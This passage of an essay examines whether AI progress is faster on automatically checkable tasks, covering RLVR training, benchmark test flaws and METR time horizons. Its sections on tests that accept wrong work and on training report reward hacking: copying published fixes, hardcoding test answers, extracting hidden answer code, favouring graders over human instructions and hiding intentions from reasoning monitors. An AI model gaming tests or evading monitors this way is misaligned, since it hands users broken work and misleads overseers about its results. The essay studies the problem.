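Google's AlphaEvolve applies the same idea to problems with a graded score. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an evaluator runs and scores the new version, and the system feeds the best programs back to the model as starting points. Wei calls it a clever form of "guess-and-check" and gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Any arrangement is easy to check, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon is measurable progress, so the scores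 can guide the search long before it reaches the best answer.

Wei adds that such a search is free to overfit, or exploit details of one problem in ways that won't work on any other. One solution is enough for an unsolved problem worth a lot of money, whereas an ordinary machine learning model fails if it can't handle new cases. However, the search leaves the model no better at the next problem. Developers can combine the two routes by training on what a search finds. For R1, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning question, kept only the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on about 600,000 of them.

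Search needs a checker when the model is used. A student with a new contest problem doesn't have one, so they must choose among the attempts in another way, such as taking the most common answer. With 16 attempts per question, this raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%.

Voting only works when answers are short enough to match exactly, so it can't be used for a strategy memo. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) instead choose the attempt whose final part the model wrote with the least uncertainty, measured by the probabilities it gave to alternative words. This did about as well as voting on mathematics, science and coding questions, and it beat single attempts by 20% at producing engineering designs, where voting is impractical. But a model can be confident and wrong,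 and selection can't help if every attempt is bad. For problems on which the model always failed, they had to supply hints or an expert's grading criteria.

### How little one verdict tells the model

A pass or a failure is very little information to get from a long piece of work. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates how little in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Information theory measures the content of a verdict in bits. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, one verdict carries on average

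$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when $p$ is 50%. At 25%, the rate in the example of the bug fix, it is 0.81, and at 1% it is only 0.08, because a failure is then no surprise.

Ord compares this with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. He estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of that stage. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets one verdict, so it receives at most 1 bit, while the same amount of text in pre-training would provide about 30,000. Ord guesses that an agent uses a million tokens per attempt at a task that takes a person an hour and a half. Overall, he estimates that pre-training provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much information per hour of computing as reinforcement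 learning.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord gives reasons to discount them. Developers can award partial credit, which carries more than one bit. Bits also differ in value. Learning whether a bug fix worked is more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. R1-Zero's large improvement on AIME, from 5.3 million verdicts, suggests that a few well-chosen bits can greatly improve a model that has already learned a lot.

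The estimate still reveals a weakness in the first premise. Longer tasks take more time and compute to attempt, even if checking the result stays quick. A test suite might run in ten seconds whether the agent worked for a minute or a week, and either attempt yields only one verdict. A quick checker therefore speeds up training most when attempts are also short.

Ord explains the method's success by saying that reinforcement learning builds great skill in a narrow area, whereas pre-training improves thousands of areas at once. If he is right, progress on checkable tasks will do little for other tasks. The evidence is mixed. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than fine-tuning on examples. It also cites work in which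 reasoning learned through RLVR helped models much less with general questions than with checkable ones.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model new abilities or makes it reliable at things it could already do sometimes. Reliability alone would be valuable, especially to someone who receives a single answer and can't check it. But if RLVR only adds reliability, a checker can't take a field much further than the base model's best attempts.

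The standard test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

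Lucky guesses might explain this, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the GSM8K problems it found hardest. For 24 of the 25 problems it had solved, at least one attempt used sound reasoning throughout. They concluded that the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions, and that training had made some of the base model's rarer solutions disappear. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

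Other experiments from 2025 tested models on problems unlike those in training. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models much better at individual mathematical skills, but that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new strategy. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reported a more favourable result with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and to build expressions with structures they had not seen.

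These findings conflict less than they seem to, because combining familiar steps in a new way is different from inventing a new step. Two papers fit that reading. In *Composition-RL* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems solved 73.7% of chains of three problems, compared with 46.4% for one trained on single problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned from examples to reason forwards, backwards or both ways. During reinforcement learning, the models that knew both ways learned which one suited each problem, while those that knew only one stopped improving at about 50% or 60% and never found the other.

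The newest replies to Yue and colleagues dispute the claim that training adds nothing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but as training went on, the model became unable to solve a growing number of others that it had been able to solve before. A problem with a true success rate of one in 1,000 would go unsolved in 256 attempts 77% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems on rare occasions. Pass@k can't distinguish a very rare ability from an absent one, which weakens the strongest claims on both sides.

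The losses matter in practice because searching against a checker helps most on problems a model solves only occasionally, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out. If training removes those occasional successes, the model improves on single attempts but becomes less useful for search. The paper tested one family of models on two mathematics benchmarks, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

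Cai and colleagues tried to push the limit outwards. In each of three rounds, they had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems at or just past the edge of what the student could solve, trained the student on them, and then ran GRPO. Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. So the limit can move, but the checker didn't move it alone, because the teacher supplied solutions that the student had failed to find. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

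Three papers from autumn 2026 examine what training changes in a model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the untrained model could solve all of them when allowed up to 64 attempts. Much of the gain came from better formatting, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers the model gave but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

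In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that could reconcile the two sides. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with some digits common in the data and others rare, then continued training it with GRPO. Training on the common digits only improved what the network already did well, and pass@k fell. Training on the rare ones raised pass@k at first, until the network began to forget the common ones. A network that started from random parameters showed no such decline. Nguyen and colleagues argue that language models similarly stay close to what they learned in pre-training, improve quickly on problems they can already partly solve, and need long training on hard problems to learn anything new.

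On this account, RLVR should look like sharpening in mathematics and code, which pre-training has already covered extensively, and like learning on unfamiliar puzzles. The experiments roughly fit this pattern. However, the models in these disputes are small. Yue and colleagues compared mathematics results on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Cai and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion, while R1-Zero had more than 600 billion. Neither result settles what much longer training does for the largest models.

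## What passing an automated test does and does not show

The training loop and the repeated search both rely on the checker being right. That is a safe assumption for a proof checker. A test suite gives a weaker guarantee because it covers a limited number of inputs and depends on someone's idea of the right results. It can pass a program that is wrong or fail one that is right, and some aspects of code quality don't affect test results at all. Code with tests is the standard example of cheap verification, so large errors here would weaken the argument in its best case.

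### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks DeepSeek used to test R1, shows how tests can be too strict. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, each based on an issue (a bug report or request) that the project's developers resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. Its fix must pass two hidden sets of tests, one that fails on the old code and one that checks that nothing else has broken.

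OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three engineers had checked each candidate problem for faults such as unfair tests. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full set is flawed.

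In over a third of the audited problems, the tests required one particular implementation. In one, the task was to make a diagram tool show the types of variables, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 19%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests check for three.

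A model can still pass such tests if it has seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On another problem, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The leading models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These figures imply that models passed at least a third of the broken tasks, since they failed only about 20% of all tasks. Some broken tasks have tests too lenient to catch an incomplete fix, the fault human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's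 tasks. On other broken tasks, the models may have found the answer somewhere else.

### Tests that accept wrong work

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes a check for copied answers by Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 and classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the published fix instead of working one out. When Cursor cut off access to the published fixes, the pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The copied fixes covered about 55% of all tasks, but the pass rate fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks by itself.

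Copying a known fix inflates a benchmark score but does little harm to users, who would usually be glad to have the fix. Code that only satisfies the tests is worse, because the user receives something that doesn't work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how often that happens when agents build whole systems. Its 30 tasks range from a small parser for data files to an operating system kernel. The agent sees a written specification and tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination, as a real user would use them. The difference between the two pass rates shows how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the work.

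Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. One database passed all of them but only 35% of the hidden ones, because each type of query worked alone but failed when combined with others. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps.

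Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but most of it looks like ordinary incomplete work, and they found few deliberate exploits. In the clearest one, an agent was meant to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Instead, it worked out the expected output of every visible test program in advance and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table over the real compiler because it scored higher.

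Another way to catch deliberate exploits is to set problems that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, reports that Claude Mythos Preview gamed the tests on 37.5% of such problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. Both rates were lower than those of any earlier model in the comparison.

Exploits can make a model's ability very hard to measure. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number a robust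 measurement.

It isn't clear whether better models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports conflicting results. Jain saw more cheating in newer models, except OpenAI's, while SpecBench found smaller gaps in stronger models. The two measured different things, since copying a fix takes skill and leaving a database half-finished does not. The survey also cites evidence that models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

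### Qualities that no test covers

A software fix has to work, but other people also have to be able to read it, change it and fit it in with the rest of the project. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared these two standards on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the tests that human developers had written for their own fixes, and it passed those tests in 38% of runs.

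METR staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts and found none ready to merge into the project's code. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. One still got the core function wrong. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had needed per issue.

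Four passing attempts are very few, and the reviewers didn't work on the projects. METR (2026) improved on both points by having four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the tests. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

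To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even then, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, and the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Maintainers rejected some fixes only for poor style, and others because they broke other parts of the code or failed to solve the issue.

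The study shows that a pass rate overstates how much of the models' work a project could use unchanged. It doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a rejected fix. The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. This is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

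These results fit the first premise, since the models were better at the part of the work that tests can score. But the models were improving at the untested part too. Most of the progress between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

Newer models still fall short of maintainers' standards on difficult tasks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and listed what they would require before merging a fix. A fix that misses any essential requirement scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

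One of the tasks asks for a function that prints all of a program's warnings. For a multi-line warning, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, so a test of the program's behaviour would not detect this. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another.

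Security is also harder to test, because a test can't rule out every way in. It can only check specific ones, such as whether a login page rejects a particular wrong password.

### How much a pass is worth

How far to trust a pass depends on the tests and also on how often the model is right to begin with. Let $c$ be the share of attempts that are correct, $s$ the share of correct attempts that pass, and $f$ the share of wrong attempts that pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a passing attempt is correct is

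$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{c\,s}{c\,s + (1-c)\,f}$$

Suppose the tests pass 95% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows the results for 2,000 attempts at an ordinary task, which the model gets right 40% of the time, and 2,000 at a hard task, which it gets right 5% of the time.

| | Ordinary task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 800 | 100 |
| Correct attempts that pass | 760 | 95 |
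| Wrong attempts | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| Wrong attempts that pass | 240 | 380 |
| Share of passing attempts that are correct | 76% | 20% |

The tests are equally accurate in both columns, but a pass is weaker evidence of a correct solution on the hard task because many more of the attempts are wrong. In practice the tests are probably also less accurate on hard tasks, since the gaps in SpecBench grew with program size.

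Error rates vary a lot between real benchmarks. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, found in an audit that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong work and rejected 24% of correct work, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests. If a model is right 5% of the time, these rates mean that work that passes is correct 32% of the time on SWE-Bench Pro and 95% of the time on DeepSWE. Datacurve was assessing its own product, and an AI judge decided which work was correct, so the true difference may be smaller. Still, the calculation shows that the most useful improvement to tests for hard tasks is to accept fewer wrong attempts, even if they then reject a few more correct ones.

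The same arithmetic limits the value of making many attempts and keeping one that passes. A long search for a Lean proof can work even if only 1 attempt in 1,000 is valid, because Lean rejects the rest. At the same success rate, fewer than 1 in 200 attempts that pass the tests in the table would be correct, and searching longer wouldn't raise that share.

For the second premise, this means tests justify delegation best where the model is already reliable. Someone who hands over a routine bug fix can put a fair amount of trust in a passing test. For a task at the edge of the model's ability, they would need much better tests or another kind of check.

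### Why training widens a flaw

A flawed test does more damage in training than in a single use, because RLVR strengthens whatever passes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task. In 980 of them it tries to solve the problem honestly and succeeds 10% of the time, which gives 98 passes. In the other 20 it exploits a weakness in the tests and always passes. The exploits make up 2% of the attempts but 17% of the passes, and each pass gets the same reward. After the update the model uses the exploit more often, so the next round rewards it more often. On an easy task where honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, the exploits would make up only about 2% of the passes, so training would barely favour them.

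*The Verification Horizon* shows this happening in a real training run. The Qwen Team trained a coding model against tests with and without a monitor that looked for shortcuts, such as finding the published fix, and reduced the reward for attempts that used them. Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts, and late in training the rate of honest passes fell sharply. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

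| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by a monitored shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |

The model learned to solve more problems without shortcuts once shortcuts stopped earning reward. However, the team used the same monitor to penalize shortcuts and to count them, so any shortcut it missed counts as a legitimate pass. The team kept adding patterns to the monitor during training because the model kept finding new shortcuts.

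Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which, as training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions when the two conflicted. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can also fail, because if developers reward the model for reasoning that looks innocent, it can learn to hide its intentions and cheat anyway.

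Tests that reject correct work harm training too, because the update makes the model less likely to produce good solutions. They also make it harder to find tasks of the right difficulty. *The Verification Horizon* found far more badly designed tasks among those a model never solved than among those it solved often. A developer who collects unsolved tasks to challenge a model will therefore collect many that no honest attempt can pass. When the Qwen Team filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, training produced better results on two benchmarks and about the same on a third.

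None of this refutes the first premise. Models have improved a great deal at coding despite flawed tests, and a test that is usually right still rewards good work more often than bad. But as models get better at finding the remaining flaws, developers have to keep repairing the tests.

### Stronger tests and formal specifications

DeepSWE shows one way to write better tests. Epoch AI describes the benchmark's 113 tasks as original, so there is no published fix to copy, and the hand-written tests check what a program does without requiring a particular implementation. For FrontierCode, each maintainer tried to pass their own tests with a deliberately incomplete solution, then wrote a valid alternative to make sure the tests accepted it. When a task required the model to write tests, the graders ran those tests on the original, unfixed code, where a useful test should fail.

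The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, or over 6,000 hours in total. That much expert time is worthwhile for a benchmark or training task that developers will use thousands of times, but rarely for a firm that needs one bug fixed.

Keeping some tests hidden stops an agent from memorizing the answers, but doesn't necessarily help it do the work. Zhao and colleagues instead showed agents more tests that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, where the agent had the skill but lacked the information. It grew by 25 points on the compiler task, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy so many conflicting demands at once.

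Property-based testing covers more inputs without anyone having to write down each answer. The developer states a rule that should always hold, and a program generates hundreds of random inputs to look for a violation. For a function that sorts a list, the rule might be that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before. A table of memorized answers would soon fail, because the inputs keep changing. But a function that always returns an empty list would pass, since an empty list is never out of order. To catch that function, the developer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

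A formal specification states the rules in a mathematical language, and a proof can then establish that the program obeys them for every possible input, including those no test covers. But the developer may still have forgotten a rule or got one wrong. Keles points out that two people asked to test the same system would not write the same tests, because they have different ideas of what counts as correct. When a model translates a plain-English description into a formal specification, the result also depends on guesses about anything the description leaves vague.

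Even checking the specification is difficult to automate. *The Verification Horizon* describes an AI judge that checked coding tasks for unclear instructions and for tests that did not match the instructions. On a scale where 100 means no missed cases and no false alarms, it scored up to 95 for unclear instructions but at most 81 for mismatched tests.

A formal proof would not have caught the fault in Karpathy's homemade app, which matched purchases to accounts by email address. That matching rule could have been the formal specification, and the app would have followed it for every purchase. To find the fault, somebody had to know that people use more than one email address and that customers expect to get what they paid for.

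## Measured progress on checkable and judgment-heavy tasks

The first premise is that models improve faster at work a program can check than at work it can't. Faulty tests make coding models look better than they are, but testing the premise means comparing rates of improvement, which requires scores on both kinds of work, for the same models, over several years. Researchers have plenty of scores for checkable work, but those for judgment-heavy work are few, recent and hard to compare with anything else.

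### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizons come closest to a common scale, because they express the difficulty of any task as the time a person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes over each task. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a logistic curve, shaped like a flattened S, to predict the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. In a simple form the curve is

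$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, since the formula gives 50% when $t = h$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. If $\beta$ is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of just over an hour and a half.

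The early estimates relied on three sets of tasks, mostly in software: tasks that take a person seconds, longer programming tasks, and research problems in machine learning. METR (2026) revised the suite in January and found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. The newest models already failed few of the tasks, so METR needed harder ones.

### The judgment tasks of November 2026

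METR published the harder tasks on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on skills that matter for automating AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Time horizons were still growing exponentially, doubling every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year.

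Two of the open-ended tasks call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

But Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is compatible with the earlier finding if a design can meet a minimum standard without being something METR would want to use. On that reading, models are worse at designing evaluations than at coding, but they improved noticeably in a year.

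It is unclear whether models improved more slowly on judgment-heavy tasks than on coding. Over the same year, time horizons on the main suite grew roughly tenfold, but nobody knows how many doublings the change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" represents. The philosophy result is a single comparison with people, so it gives no trend. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on them.

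### Real research tasks at OpenAI

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on how coding agents were affecting the company's research. OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to verify.

This fits the first premise, but the two sets of tasks differ in more than how easy they are to check. Work inside a company often depends on unwritten knowledge, such as why a colleague abandoned an approach. In its 2025 study of software fixes, METR tried to rule out missing context as an explanation by choosing projects whose developers communicate in public and reading every issue to make sure it could be solved without private information. The agent's fixes still weren't ready to merge, so missing context can't fully explain weak results on real work, though it may account for much of the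 gap at OpenAI.

Success rates on OpenAI's own tasks don't closely track how easy the work is to check either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of a trained model for its users. Inference code is fairly easy to test, since a faster version should still produce the same outputs, while monitoring a training run takes some judgment about which oddities matter. If ease of checking decided everything, agents should have done better on the inference tasks. Those tasks may simply have been much harder, a problem that affects any comparison of pass rates between two kinds of work.

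In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) quantifies the gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam uses models' scores on a broader capability index to estimate their time horizons on METR's scale. At an 80% success rate, these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal tasks and 41 times as long as Google's.

### A constant gap or a widening one

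A 33-fold gap sounds enormous, but the size of a gap says little about whether it will last. Suppose the horizon in one field is $R$ times as long as in another, and both double every $T$ months. The ratio then never changes, and the second field reaches the first field's present level after

$$T \log_2 R$$

months. With $R = 33$ and $T = 3.6$, that is about 18 months. If horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks grow as fast as METR's, real research work is only a year and a half behind the benchmark. Few people would call that a long time, so a gap of this size does not by itself support the fourth premise.

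The gap widens only if the field that is behind also grows more slowly. In the following example, a model starts with a horizon of 8 hours on checkable work and 15 minutes on judgment-heavy work, a ratio of 32. The checkable horizon doubles every four months. The judgment-heavy horizon doubles every four months in one case and every eight in the other. "Months behind" is how long the judgment-heavy horizon will take, from a given date, to reach the length of the checkable horizon on that date.

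| | Checkable work | Judgment, doubling every 4 months | Months behind | Judgment, doubling every 8 months | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 hours | 15 minutes | 20 | 15 minutes | 40 |
| In one year | 64 hours | 2 hours | 20 | 42 minutes | 52 |
| In two years | 512 hours | 16 hours | 20 | 2 hours | 64 |

Today's measurements look identical in both cases, so you can't tell from the first row alone whether judgment-heavy work will follow 20 months later or fall further behind every year. The difference in hours doesn't distinguish the cases either, because it grows in both, from under 8 hours to nearly 500 or more.

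In July 2025, METR compared growth rates across fields using nine benchmarks that ranged from science questions and contest mathematics to video and self-driving. Time horizons differed more than a hundredfold. Many reasoning and coding benchmarks had horizons of an hour or longer, while agents that operated a computer through its screen managed about two minutes. The median doubling time was about four months, but individual benchmarks ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, so some gaps between fields were widening. Nearly all of these benchmarks were scored automatically, however. The comparison therefore shows that checkable fields can progress at very different speeds, but it does not establish how judgment-heavy fields compare with them.

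There is less direct evidence on judgment-heavy tasks. Maintainers' scores for AI-written fixes rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference was too uncertain to establish a trend. Naam also argues that the gap at OpenAI is widening, because the company's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. But one or two model releases can account for most of the growth over five months. Naam is also comparing a measurement with a projection, and the projection may have been too steep for every kind of work.

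Even a well-measured growth rate can change when the tasks used to measure it change. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Growth rates for coding and judgment are necessarily estimated from different tasks, so a gap between them would have to be larger than this to mean much.

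### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides the most dramatic evidence of rapid progress in a checkable field. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

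The change has been very fast. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reported only that mathematics had sped up "somewhat". It found three problems across five well-known lists that people had solved with AI that year.

Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. If models did best where results are easiest to check, most of their results should have been counterexamples, because a single case that refutes a general statement is often quicker to confirm than a long proof.

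A large release by OpenAI in October shows the same pattern. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 open problems in the release, from about 4,000 that the company gave its model. The model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%, typically with about three hours of ordinary computing per result. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, so for most of the rest a reader has to follow an argument in prose. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Models can therefore produce a great deal of good mathematics that has no automatic check, although they may have learned to do so by training on checkable problems.

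These counts cover problems that people had already posed. They don't measure whether a model can choose a fruitful question or a useful definition, which is the judgment-heavy part of mathematics.

### Cheap scoring without faster progress

Not all other fields where results are easy to check have sped up. METR looked for changes in the rate of public discoveries around the start of 2026 and found that reports of security flaws rose sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. Disclosures for OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, rose from 6 to 39 by early August.

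Optimization showed no such jump, although it is among the easiest tasks to score. METR followed seven long-running records, including the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. Every new version of Stockfish plays 20,000 games against the same opponent, which gives a precise score without human judgment. The program has gained around 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and METR found no gain that anyone attributed to AI.

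METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle" and suggests that people may have spent far more on finding security flaws, that models may be worse at optimization, or that AI companies may be keeping their improvements secret. The first explanation fits Karpathy's amendment that laboratories must also care about a task. A cheap and accurate score was not enough to make progress visibly faster by August.

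The security figures also show how a count can grow faster than what it is meant to measure. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws grew 45% compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew 10%. The second figure may catch up, since attackers can exploit a flaw months after it is disclosed, but many of the newly found flaws may also be minor.

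### How the choice of benchmarks biases the record

A benchmark needs a way to score answers, so the record of AI progress covers mostly tasks that are easy to score. METR notes that when a field has a single number to track, the number generally comes from problems whose answers take little effort to check. Nobody keeps a list of the 100 most-discussed questions in corporate strategy with the date each was settled, so if models had become much better at market-entry advice in 2026, no chart like djbinder's would show it.

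Pass-or-fail grading can hide progress even when somebody does measure judgment. Suppose the quality of a model's evaluation designs follows a bell curve, and METR's staff count only the designs good enough to use:

| Average quality, relative to the bar | Share good enough to use | Expected number out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 2 below | 2.3% | 0.5 |
| 1 below | 16% | 3.2 |
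| At the bar | 50% | 10 |

Each row improves on the previous one by the same amount. The first improvement would probably go unnoticed because the most likely count is still zero, but the last would look like a breakthrough. METR's finding that no design was useful is therefore compatible with a lot of progress, and its verbal ratings suggest there was some.

The example depends on a scale of quality that nobody has. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the pace of AI progress need an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability has this property, including time horizons. Human working time is measured in equal units, but going from one minute to two may be a smaller or larger advance in ability than going from one week to two.

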